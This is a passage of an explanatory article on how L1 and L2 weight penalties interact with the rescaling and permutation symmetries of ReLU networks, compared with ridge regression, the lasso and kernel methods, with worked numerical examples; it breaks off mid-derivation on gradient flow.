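# Weight penalties and the scale and permutation symmetries of deep networks

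## What do weight penalties do, and which changes to the weights leave a network's output the same?

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. A weight penalty is an extra term in the quantity that training minimizes, and it grows with the size of the weights. People add one hoping to get a simpler function or a network whose weights they can interpret. In a deep network, though, many weight settings compute exactly the same function, some with large weights and some with small ones, so training can often lower the penalty without changing the function.

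### Neurons, losses and penalties

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and usually adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a fixed function, the activation, to the total. The most important activation here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs. A deep network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. The layers before the final one are called hidden layers.

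For example, a hidden ReLU neuron might have incoming weights 3 and 4, no bias, and an outgoing weight of 0.2. Its contribution to the network's output is 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), which equals 1.4 when both inputs are 1.

The loss measures how badly the network does on the training examples, usually as an average error. Gradient descent lowers it step by step: at each step the algorithm computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a little way downhill. The learning rate η sets how far. With a penalty, the algorithm goes downhill on

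loss + λ·penalty,

where the number λ sets the penalty's strength. The two classic choices are

- the L2 penalty, ½·(w₁² + w₂² + …), half the sum of the squared weights;
- the L1 penalty, |w₁| + |w₂| + …, the sum of their absolute values.

For the example neuron the L2 penalty is ½·(9 + 16 + 0.04) = 12.52 and the L1 penalty is 7.2.

The slope of the L2 penalty is proportional to the weight, so its pull toward zero fades as the weight shrinks, and the weight seldom reaches zero. The L1 penalty pulls with the same strength however small the weight is, so it can take a weight that contributes little to the fit all the way to zero.

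Under plain gradient descent, the L2 penalty turns each step into w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·(slope of the loss). Each step first shrinks every weight slightly, which is why the method is also called weight decay. L2 penalties and weight decay differ under Adam, a popular optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent slopes. Adam divides the penalty's contribution by that measure too, so the shrinkage varies from weight to weight. *Adaptive L2 Regularization in Person Re-Identification* (2020) reports that Loshchilov and colleagues cleared up the long-standing confusion between the two. Language-model training now normally shrinks the weights directly.

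### Why people add them

The traditional reason for penalizing large weights is to prevent overfitting. A network with many weights can fit the random quirks of its training examples and then do badly on new ones. Small weights are supposed to make its function smoother, so that it can't fit every quirk. This reason is now somewhat less convincing. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that in modern training the data points far outnumber the weights, which makes overfitting unlikely, and credits weight decay mainly with steadier training and a lower final loss.

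Another reason to want sparse weights is that a neuron with a handful of nonzero connections is easier to understand than one with thousands. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) while holding most of the weights at zero. They could then isolate and understand small circuits for particular tasks, though the models were somewhat less capable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for where the removal mattered, and checked the rule on new text. In two sparse transformers, about 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed the strictest version of the test, against 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparsity helped, but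 most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed. Gao and colleagues used an L0 constraint, which caps the number of nonzero weights, so their results may not carry over to an L1 penalty.

### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by c, divide its outgoing weight by c, and the two changes cancel. With c = 0.2 the example neuron becomes

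0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) = 1·ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂).

The two sides agree for every input, but half the sum of squares has fallen from 12.52 to 1, and the sum of absolute values from 7.2 to 2.4. Scaling in the other direction, with c = 10, gives incoming weights of 30 and 40, an outgoing weight of 0.02 and an L2 penalty of about 1,250. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, use a single neuron of this kind to argue that the weights alone do not capture the complexity of the function.

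If the neuron has a bias, c must multiply it too. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write the change for a whole layer at once. A diagonal matrix D of positive numbers multiplies the layer's weights and biases, and its inverse multiplies the next layer's weights from the right. A layer of d neurons therefore has d independent scaling factors. This rescaling fails for tanh and the sigmoid, two older S-shaped activations, and for ReLU when c is negative.

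### Scaling weights that feed a normalization layer

Many networks normalize a layer's totals before applying the activation. Neuron i's total, aᵢ, is the weighted sum of its inputs before any bias is added. The three common methods are batch normalization (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015, *Batch Normalization*), layer normalization (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016, *Layer Normalization*), and root mean square (RMS) normalization (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019, *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*).

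| Method | Output for neuron i | Statistics taken over | What can change scale freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | gᵢ·(aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ + bᵢ | the examples in a training batch, for each neuron separately | the incoming weights of any one neuron |
| Layer normalization | gᵢ·(aᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ | the neurons of the layer, for each example separately | the layer's whole weight matrix |
| RMS normalization | gᵢ·aᵢ/r + bᵢ, with r = √((a₁² + … + aₙ²)/n) | the neurons of the layer, for each example separately | the layer's whole weight matrix |

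Here μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation. The learned multiplier gᵢ is the gain, and bᵢ is a learned shift.

Suppose we add batch normalization to the example neuron and give it a batch of two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With incoming weights 3 and 4, the totals are 3 and 4, with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so they normalize to −1 and +1. With incoming weights 0.6 and 0.8, the totals are 0.6 and 0.8, with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1, and they also normalize to −1 and +1. The network's output therefore stays the same without any change to the outgoing weight. Incoming weights of 0.003 and 0.004 would give the same result, and their L2 penalty is only 0.0000125.

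Layer and RMS normalization compute their statistics across neurons, so scaling a single neuron's incoming weights changes the output. If the layer has a second neuron with incoming weights 1 and 0, the input (1, 1) gives totals of 7 and 1, whose root mean square r is 5. RMS normalization (with gains of 1 and no shift) then gives 1.4 and 0.2. Dividing all four weights by 5 doesn't change these outputs, but dividing only the first neuron's weights by 5 changes them to roughly 1.15 and 0.82.

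Weights are scale-invariant if multiplying them by any positive number leaves the network's output the same. In practice the invariance is very slightly inexact because implementations, starting with Ioffe and Szegedy's, add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The position of the normalization layer matters much more because, as Ba and colleagues note, normalizing a layer's input before the weights act on it does not make those weights scale-invariant.

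### Swapping neurons

Nothing in a hidden layer depends on the order of its neurons. The two-neuron network

0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁)

computes the same function with its terms the other way round. In the network's tables of numbers the swap is a real change: the rows (3, 4) and (1, 0) of the first weight matrix trade places, and the outgoing weights go from (0.2, −2) to (−2, 0.2). This permutation symmetry holds for any activation, as long as all the neurons in the layer use the same one. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, which is already 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

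Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when rescaling and reordering can't turn one into the other. Deng and colleagues prove that rescaling and reordering are the only quasianalytic symmetries (a broad class of smooth ones) that work at every weight setting, but particular settings have others. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the example of a neuron with incoming weight 0, which outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, although no rescaling turns one bias into the other. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue duplicated neurons that together compute what one neuron could, and groups of neurons whose contributions cancel out. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) finds redundancies that appear only when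 layers are stacked. In what follows, "equivalent weights" means settings that compute the same function and differ only by rescaling, by the scaling that normalization permits, or by reordering. The weights of a ReLU network are never identifiable, meaning that the function it computes never determines them uniquely.

### The smallest equivalent penalty

Since equivalent weights have the same loss, minimizing loss plus penalty also minimizes the penalty within each set of equivalent weights. The smallest equivalent penalty of a weight setting is the lowest value the penalty takes among its equivalents, or the lower limit if the penalty only approaches that value. Replacing the penalty with this quantity doesn't change the minimum of the total, so the penalty affects which function is selected only through this quantity. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) took the minimum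 over rescalings of a penalty on the largest incoming weights, and obtained a measure that rescaling cannot change.

Ongie and Parhi define a broader quantity, the representation cost, as the lowest penalty over all weights that compute the function. It can be lower than any penalty reachable by rescaling. Two copies of the example neuron with outgoing weights 0.2 and −0.2 cancel and compute zero. Rescaling can lower their joint L2 penalty only to 2, but the representation cost is 0 because a network with all its weights at zero also computes zero. Even a very weak L2 penalty favors weights that are small in this broader sense. For networks with one hidden layer, *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves that as λ goes to zero, the minimizing weights can converge only to the smallest-norm weights that compute a best-fitting function.

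What remains of a penalty depends on the symmetry, and there are three possibilities.

The smallest equivalent penalty may be zero for every function. This happens when all the weights under an L2 or L1 penalty are scale-invariant, since they can shrink towards zero without affecting the output. (They can't reach zero, because normalization would then divide zero by zero.) The penalty then places no restriction on the function. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows that multiplying the weights by α has the same effect on the penalized loss as replacing λ by λα², so a change of scale can compensate for any choice of λ. It concludes that the penalty shrinks the weights but does not make the function simpler.

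The lowest L2 penalty that rescaling can reach may also be positive and differ between functions. It is 1 for the example neuron and 2 for a neuron with twice the output, 0.4·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂). As written, the two neurons have nearly equal penalties, 12.52 and 12.58. The minimum penalty does favor some functions over others, but it is a different penalty from the one in the code. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) works out the best rescaling for each neuron. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) explains that, as a result, an L2 penalty in a ReLU network behaves like a kind of L1 penalty and switches whole neurons off, whereas in a linear model it shrinks weights without zeroing them.

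Finally, the penalty may be the same for all sets of weights that produce the same output. Reordering neurons moves the weights around without changing their values, so the L1 and L2 penalties are the same for every ordering. They still restrict the function just as much, but they cannot favour one arrangement of the neurons over another, such as one that places related neurons near each other.

All of this concerns where the minimum lies, but the path that training takes towards it does depend on which of the equivalent weights the network has. Suppose the example neuron receives the input (1, 1), the loss falls by one unit for each unit of extra output, and the learning rate is 0.01. Starting from 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), one step of gradient descent raises the output from 1.4 to about 1.89. Starting from the equivalent 1·ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), the same step raises it to about 1.44. Neyshabur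 and colleagues saw this effect in networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons. When they rescaled randomly chosen neurons by large factors before training, gradient descent did far worse, although the rescaling left the starting function unchanged.

A penalty that does not restrict the function can therefore still change which function training reaches. Under normalization, it does this by changing the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate corrected for the size of the weights. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) finds that this accounts for most of weight decay's effect on the training loss of language models, even though transformers are not exactly scale-invariant.

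## Why does a weight penalty have a fixed meaning in linear and kernel models?

A linear model multiplies each input number, or feature, by a coefficient and adds up the products. The features come with the data, so training adjusts only the coefficients, and no later layer can cancel a change in one of them. Shrinking a coefficient therefore changes the predictions. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) traces the L2-penalized linear model, ridge regression, to a 1970 proposal by Hoerl and Kennard, and the L1-penalized version, the lasso, to 1996.

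### Ridge regression and the lasso

Put the training examples in the rows of a matrix X, with one column per feature, and the target values in a vector y. With coefficients β, the model's predictions are Xβ. Ridge regression minimizes

½‖y − Xβ‖² + ½λ‖β‖²,

where ‖·‖² means the sum of squares. Setting the slope to zero gives a closed formula for the best coefficients:

β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The lasso minimizes ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + …) and usually has no closed formula. An exception is the case of orthogonal features, where multiplying any two columns entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. Each coefficient then has its own separate solution. Write zⱼ for the sum of feature j times the target over all examples, and dⱼ for the sum of feature j's squares. The two solutions are

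- ridge: βⱼ = zⱼ/(dⱼ + λ);
- lasso: βⱼ = sign(zⱼ)·max(|zⱼ| − λ, 0)/dⱼ.

The lasso formula is the soft-threshold rule. It moves zⱼ toward zero by λ, and sets the coefficient to exactly zero if |zⱼ| is no larger than λ. (The threshold is λ/2 in van Wieringen (2015), in *Lecture notes on ridge regression*, because the squared error there lacks the factor ½.)

The function 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ exactly fits four examples with features (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and targets 3.5, 2.5, −2.5 and −3.5. For these examples, z₁ = 12, z₂ = 2 and d₁ = d₂ = 4. With λ = 4, ridge gives weights of 12/8 = 1.5 and 2/8 = 0.25. The lasso gives (12 − 4)/4 = 2 for the first weight and 0 for the second, because z₂ is below the threshold of 4.

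| Fit | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 0.5 |
| Ridge, λ = 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Ridge, λ = 12 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Lasso, λ = 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 12 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge has halved both coefficients, and the lasso has dropped the weaker feature.

### One function, one set of coefficients

Suppose two coefficient vectors β and β′ make the same predictions on the training data, so that X(β − β′) = 0. If X has full column rank, meaning that no feature is a weighted sum of the others on these examples, then β = β′. The coefficients are therefore identifiable, and a vector with a lower penalty must represent a different function. For example, the L2 penalty of 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ is ½·(9 + 0.25) = 4.625. No other coefficients give the same function, so this is also its smallest equivalent penalty. This assumes that the penalty acts on the coefficients themselves, not on separate factors whose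 product gives each coefficient.

The penalty strength λ has a fixed meaning too. Raising it from 4 to 12 halves the ridge predictions in the example. Unlike a network of scale-invariant weights, a linear model cannot offset this change by resizing its coefficients.

Hastie describes how ridge multiplies the unpenalized fit along each principal direction of the data by d²/(d² + λ), where d² measures how much the examples vary in that direction. The fit therefore shrinks most in directions with little variation. In the example, d² is 4 in every direction, so setting λ = 4 halves the fit. Hastie also explains that ridge finds the most probable coefficients if they come from a bell curve around zero and λ is the noise variance divided by the variance of that curve. When the coefficients are identifiable, this assumption about them is also an assumption about which functions are likely.

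### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel methods fit curved functions with much the same machinery. A kernel K(x, x′) is a measure of similarity between two inputs, equal to the inner product of two long lists of features computed from them. The lists can be infinite, and the algorithm never needs to write them out. Each kernel comes with a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and a norm ‖f‖ for the functions in it. Kernel ridge regression looks through this whole space for the f that minimizes

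½·Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + ½λ‖f‖².

The space may have infinitely many dimensions, but the representer theorem reduces the search to one number per training example. It states that the minimizer has the form

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

*Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021) credits the representer theorem to Kimeldorf and Wahba (1971). The version in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) covers any loss that depends on f only through its values at the training inputs, and any penalty that strictly increases with ‖f‖.

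*An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2011) gives the proof for squared error. The proof splits f into a part h of the form above and a remainder g orthogonal to all such functions. In this space, the inner product of a function with K(·, xᵢ) is the function's value at xᵢ, so g is zero at every training input. By Pythagoras, ‖f‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖g‖². Dropping g therefore leaves the loss unchanged and lowers the penalty. *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces* (2012) proves, under mild conditions, that the result holds only when the penalty is a nondecreasing function of the norm, which rules out an L1 penalty on the kernel's features.

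Now let K also stand for the table of kernel values between training inputs. Then the squared norm of f is αᵀKα, and the best α is (K + λI)⁻¹y. Several vectors α can express the same function, but they all have the same penalty. The reason is that Kα lists the values of f at the training inputs. If α and α′ give the same function, then Kα = Kα′, and since K is symmetric,

αᵀKα = αᵀKα′ = (Kα)ᵀα′ = α′ᵀKα′.

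For example, take two training inputs, 1 and 2, and the kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′. The coefficients (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1) all give the function f(x) = 4x. Their sums of squares are 16, 4 and 5, so a plain L2 penalty on α would assign three different values to the same line. The kernel penalty is the square of the slope, so it is 16 for all three. It has a fixed meaning even when α is not identifiable, because it depends only on the function. With targets 4 and 8 and λ = 5, the formula gives α = (0.4, 0.8), which is the line 2x. Ordinary ridge regression on the single feature x gives the same line.

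### The units of the features

A weight penalty has a fixed meaning only once the features are fixed, including their units. Suppose x₂ in the four-example data is a distance in kilometres. In metres its values are 1,000 times larger, and the exact fit has a coefficient of 0.0005 instead of 0.5. With λ = 4 the lasso now gives (2,000 − 4)/4,000,000 = 0.000499 per metre, or 0.499 per kilometre. The lasso dropped this feature when it was measured in kilometres, but keeps it in metres with almost no shrinkage.

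Van Wieringen shows that dividing a feature by s has the same effect in ridge regression as multiplying the penalty on its coefficient by s². He illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 examples and 50 uncorrelated features, which all had the same true coefficient but variances between 0.1 and 5. Ridge shrank the coefficients of the low-variance features most. The choice of kernel also affects the penalty, since multiplying a kernel by 100 divides every function's squared norm by 100.

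Changing a feature's units resembles rescaling a ReLU neuron, because larger feature values allow a smaller coefficient. But the analyst chooses the units before training, so training cannot change them to lower the penalty.

The usual remedy is to standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes the units irrelevant. But equal effects can still be shrunk by different amounts, as *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) shows for yes-or-no features. Take 1,000 examples and two uncorrelated features, each of which adds exactly 1 to the target when it is "yes". One is "yes" in 500 examples, the other in only 10. After standardization, their z values are 500 and about 99.5. With λ = 200, the lasso estimates the first effect as 0.6 and drops the second. Dividing by the variance instead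 of the standard deviation removes this bias from the lasso but makes the estimates noisier. For ridge, the standard deviation is the right divisor.

Sardy, in *On the practice of rescaling covariates*, calls routine standardization too simplistic, and van Wieringen advises against it for gene-expression data, which laboratories have already processed to make the genes comparable. In practice, the meaning of a linear penalty depends on a judgement about what counts as an equally large change in two different features.

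### Features that overlap

Coefficients are not identifiable when one feature is an exact linear combination of others. If we add a second copy of x₁ to the four examples, only the sum of the two copies' coefficients affects the predictions, so 3 and 0 give the same predictions as 1.5 and 1.5, or 103 and −100.

Ridge still has a single solution. For a given total coefficient, the sum of squared coefficients is smallest when the copies share the total equally, and Hastie notes that identical features always get identical ridge coefficients. With λ = 4, each copy gets 12/(8 + 4) = 1. The total rises from 1.5 with one copy to 2 with two, because splitting a coefficient u equally between two copies halves its L2 penalty from ½u² to ¼u².

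Under the lasso the total is also 2, but every split of it into nonnegative weights gives the same L1 penalty and the same predictions. An algorithm may therefore return any such pair, including (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

When a model has more features than examples, its feature matrix cannot have full column rank. Even if the features are all different, many coefficient vectors then fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for new inputs. Ridge regression still has a unique solution, because adding λI makes the matrix in its formula invertible. As λ goes to zero, this solution approaches the shortest of the best-fitting coefficient vectors.

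The lasso usually has a unique solution here too. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) proves that it is unique whenever the columns of X are in general position, a technical condition that excludes certain exact coincidences between features. Feature values drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability one, however many features there are. It can fail when features are discrete or have been processed after measurement. *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ali and Tibshirani, 2018) extends the result to L1 penalties on weighted sums of the coefficients.

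When ties do occur, they can affect how the model is interpreted. Tibshirani gives a case with five examples and ten features in which two algorithms solved the same lasso problem, but one returned four nonzero coefficients and the other three. An analyst's view of whether the fourth feature mattered could therefore have depended on the software. Still, Tibshirani proves that all solutions of a lasso problem make the same predictions on the training data and have the same L1 norm, and that no two solutions give a feature coefficients of opposite signs.

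### When the lasso finds the right variables

A unique solution can still contain the wrong features. Suppose that only some features truly affect the target, and that an analyst uses the lasso to find out which. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, show that success depends on how the irrelevant features correlate with the relevant ones. Their Irrepresentable Condition requires

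|C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹·sign(β₁)| < 1

for every irrelevant feature. Here C₁₁ holds the correlations among the relevant features, C₂₁ those between irrelevant and relevant features, and β₁ the true nonzero coefficients. In words: predict the irrelevant feature from the relevant ones by linear regression, give each regression coefficient the sign of that relevant feature's true effect, and add them up. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1.

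Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated features with positive effects, and let x₃ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ + noise have no effect. The two 0.6 coefficients total 1.2, so the condition fails. Adding a small amount t to the coefficient of x₃ and subtracting 0.6t from each of the other two changes the predictions only through the noise in x₃, but lowers the L1 penalty's sum of absolute values by 0.2t. The lasso therefore includes the irrelevant feature x₃. If the effects of x₁ and x₂ had opposite signs, the total would be 0 and the condition would hold.

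For a fixed set of features, Zhao and Yu prove that under a slightly stronger form of the condition, the probability of recovering the correct signs and zeros approaches one as data accumulate. If the condition keeps failing as the dataset grows, no choice of λ makes recovery reliable. This seriously limits how far a sparse model can be read as a list of causes or mechanisms, because an analyst who doesn't know the relevant features cannot check the condition directly.

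### Sparse final layers on frozen features

The last layer of a neural network is a linear model whose features are the outputs of the layer below. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, froze everything below the last layer of trained image and text classifiers and fitted a new last layer with an elastic net, which mixes the L1 and L2 penalties. The L2 part guarantees a single best set of coefficients even if the features overlap. They also standardized the features, which removes the effect of rescaling because multiplying a neuron's output by c also multiplies its standard deviation by c, leaving the standardized feature unchanged.

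In a ResNet-50, an image classifier with 2,048 features before its last layer, about 20 features per class were enough for good accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The sparse layer chosen for further tests scored 72.2%, compared with 74.0% for the original. With only the ten largest coefficients per class, the sparse layer still scored 69.8%, but the original fell to 58.5%, so a short list of top features is a poor summary of what the model computes with its original layer.

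Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the shorter lists. Annotators saw pictures representing five of the features the model used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's coefficient, and guessed which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for random guessing.

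The method also uncovered a fault in a comment filter that had been retrained to stop treating mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the model now treated these words as evidence against toxicity. Appending "christianity" to toxic comments flipped the sparse model's prediction 74% of the time. It also flipped the original dense model's prediction on 62% of the same comments, so the fault did not come only from the new layer.

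These coefficients show which features a decision uses, but not what those features represent. To interpret the features, Wong and colleagues used separate tools, such as synthetic images that strongly activate a neuron. They concede that these images are often hard to interpret when they come from standard vision models, and they mostly show images from networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs, whose features tend to be easier for people to recognize. The weights that compute the features remain dense. Later work, such as the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues (2025), makes those layers sparse too, but the features then change during training along with the weights that use them.

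## What do L1 and L2 penalties amount to in a ReLU network without normalization?

Training can rescale a hidden ReLU neuron but not the features of a linear model, so a penalty's effect on the network's function depends on the lowest value the penalty can reach through rescaling.

### The lowest penalty for one neuron

Take a neuron with incoming weights w, a bias b and one outgoing weight a, which contributes a·ReLU(w·x + b) to the output. Rescaling by c turns w into cw, b into cb and a into a/c. Many penalties leave out the biases, and the formulas below do the same. The L2 penalty becomes

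½·(c²‖w‖₂² + a²/c²),

where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w, the square root of its sum of squares. The product of the two terms in the bracket is the same for every c. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which happens here at c² = |a|/‖w‖₂. The lowest L2 penalty is therefore

|a|·‖w‖₂.

The L1 penalty becomes c‖w‖₁ + |a|/c, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute incoming weights. By the same argument its lowest value is

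2√(|a|·‖w‖₁).

For the example neuron 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), ‖w‖₂ is 5 and ‖w‖₁ is 7. The L2 penalty is lowest at the earlier choice of c = 0.2, where it is 0.2·5 = 1. The L1 penalty is lowest at c ≈ 0.17, where it is 2√1.4 ≈ 2.37.

If a neuron has several outgoing weights v, the L2 formula becomes ‖v‖₂·‖w‖₂. In *PathProx*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state the result as a balance theorem. When a network represents its function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the incoming and outgoing weight vectors of every ReLU neuron have equal L2 norms. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* traces an early version of the theorem to 1998 and notes that few people knew of it until its rediscovery in 2015.

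The two penalties can rank neurons differently. The neuron 0.2·ReLU(5x₁) and the example neuron both have a minimum L2 penalty of 1, but 0.2·ReLU(5x₁) has a lower minimum L1 penalty, 2. The L1 penalty therefore favours neurons with few inputs, even after rescaling.

### Why both penalties switch neurons off

We define a neuron's strength as |a|·‖w‖, using the norm that matches the penalty. The lowest L2 penalty for a hidden layer is the sum of its neurons' strengths. If we rescale every neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, this sum becomes |a₁| + |a₂| + …, which is a lasso penalty on the outgoing weights. With several outputs, it becomes ‖v₁‖₂ + ‖v₂‖₂ + …, a group lasso, which penalizes the length of each group of coefficients so that all the coefficients in a group reach zero together. Each group here is one neuron's outgoing weights.

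The lowest L1 penalty depends on the square root of each strength, and this favours fewer neurons still. We can split a neuron of strength 1 into two neurons of strength 0.5 without changing the function:

| Lowest penalty | One neuron of strength 1 | Two neurons of strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| L1 | 2 | 2√0.5 + 2√0.5 ≈ 2.83 |

In ridge regression, splitting a coefficient evenly between two copies of a feature halves its L2 penalty. In a ReLU network, splitting a hidden unit's contribution evenly between two copies of the unit doesn't change the lowest L2 penalty achievable by rescaling the weights without changing the function, but it raises the lowest L1 penalty by 41%.

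A small calculation shows how each penalty removes a neuron. Suppose that a neuron has one input, that only its strength s can change, and that the loss is ½(s − t)², where t is the strength that fits best. With λ = 1, the L2 penalty adds s to the loss and the L1 penalty adds 2√s. The minimizing strengths are:

| Best-fitting strength t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the L2 penalty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
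| With the L1 penalty | 0 | 0 | 2.35 | 9.68 |

The L2 row follows the lasso's soft-threshold rule. The L1 penalty removes more neurons but shrinks the strong ones less. It sets a neuron's strength to zero when t is below about 2.38, and any neuron that remains has a strength of at least 1.59.

Under the L1 penalty, a strength of zero is always a local minimum, even when t is 10, because the square root rises infinitely steeply at zero. Once all of a neuron's weights are zero, small training steps cannot bring it back, however useful it would be.

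### One input: the total change of slope

With a single input, the lowest L2 penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in the slope of the network's output, as long as no two neurons share a kink. The graph of a·ReLU(wx + b) is flat on one side of its kink and has slope a·w on the other, so the absolute change in slope at the kink is |a|·|w|, the neuron's strength.

*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* turns this into an exact formula for networks with one hidden layer, any number of neurons and unpenalized biases. The lowest L2 penalty for a function f is

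max(∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|).

The integral is the total change of slope. The other term matters for functions such as f(x) = x. The slope of this function never changes, but the network still needs two neurons to represent it, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with a penalty of 2. That other term disappears if the network also has an unpenalized direct connection from input to output, as in the version that *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* presents.

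Many functions can share the lowest penalty. Take the four data points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0.5) and (3, 1.5). Each of these functions passes through all of them:

- ReLU(x − 1.5), with one neuron of strength 1;
- 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 2), which joins the points with straight lines;
- a smooth curve that is zero up to x = 1, follows ½(x − 1)² from 1 to 2, and continues as a straight line with slope 1.

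In all three, the slope rises from 0 to 1 without falling, so the lowest L2 penalty is 1, even though the smooth curve needs infinitely many neurons. But the lowest L1 penalty is 2 for the single neuron and 2.83 for the pair. For an approximation of the curve with n equal kinks, it is 2√n, which grows without limit as n increases.

*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* proves that joining the points with straight lines always gives one of the minimizers. In its experiment, networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons fitted the same ten points under a weak L2 penalty. Both reached the lowest possible penalty, 4.35, but they learned different functions. The comparison with the group lasso is therefore limited, because training may find a minimizer with many more neurons than data points, even though *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* explains that some minimizer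 of the L2-penalized loss always has fewer.

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the formula to d inputs. The extended formula replaces the second derivative with the Laplacian (a measure of the combined curvature in all directions) raised to the power (d + 1)/2. It then integrates the result over each hyperplane (the Radon transform) and adds up the absolute values of these integrals.

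### Deeper networks and the path norm

In a network with several hidden layers, the outgoing weights of one neuron are also incoming weights of neurons in the next layer, so we can no longer choose the best rescaling for each neuron separately. The lowest penalty generally has no short formula, but a path norm gives a lower bound on it.

A path norm combines the products of the weights along every route from an input to an output. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on each route through it by c and divides the next by c, so the products stay the same. The network 0.2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) has routes with products 0.6, 0.8 and −2. The path norm based on squares is √(0.36 + 0.64 + 4) ≈ 2.24, and the one based on absolute values is 3.4. The measure that Neyshabur and colleagues obtained in *Path-SGD* by minimizing over rescalings is a path norm.

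Let S₁, S₂, …, S_L be the sums of squared weights in the L layers of weights. Multiplying out S₁·S₂·…·S_L produces the squared product for every route, along with other terms that are never negative. The squared path norm is therefore at most S₁·S₂·…·S_L. For a given product, the sum of the S's is smallest when they are all equal, which gives

L2 penalty ≥ (L/2)·(path norm)^(2/L).

For the two-neuron network, the lower bound is 2.24 and the lowest penalty is 1 + 2 = 3. The exponent 2/L falls with depth, but rescaling cannot bring the L2 penalty to zero at any depth as long as some route has a nonzero product.

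A neuron's strength also limits how quickly its contribution can change with the input. Yang and colleagues note that moving the input by some distance changes the neuron's contribution by at most ‖v‖₂·‖w‖₂ times that distance. For the example neuron, the limit is 1 per unit of distance.

### Does training reach the balanced weights?

A training run may stop far from the lowest penalty. Without a penalty, gradient descent does almost nothing to balance a neuron. To see why, consider gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Rescaling leaves the loss L unchanged, so the loss has zero slope in the direction that increases w in proportion to itself and decreases a in proportion to itself:

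w·∂L/∂w − a·∂L/∂a = 0.

Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate −∂L/∂w and a at the rate −∂L/∂a. Hence

d/dt (‖w‖₂² − a²) = −2·(w·∂L/∂w − a·∂L/∂a) = 0.

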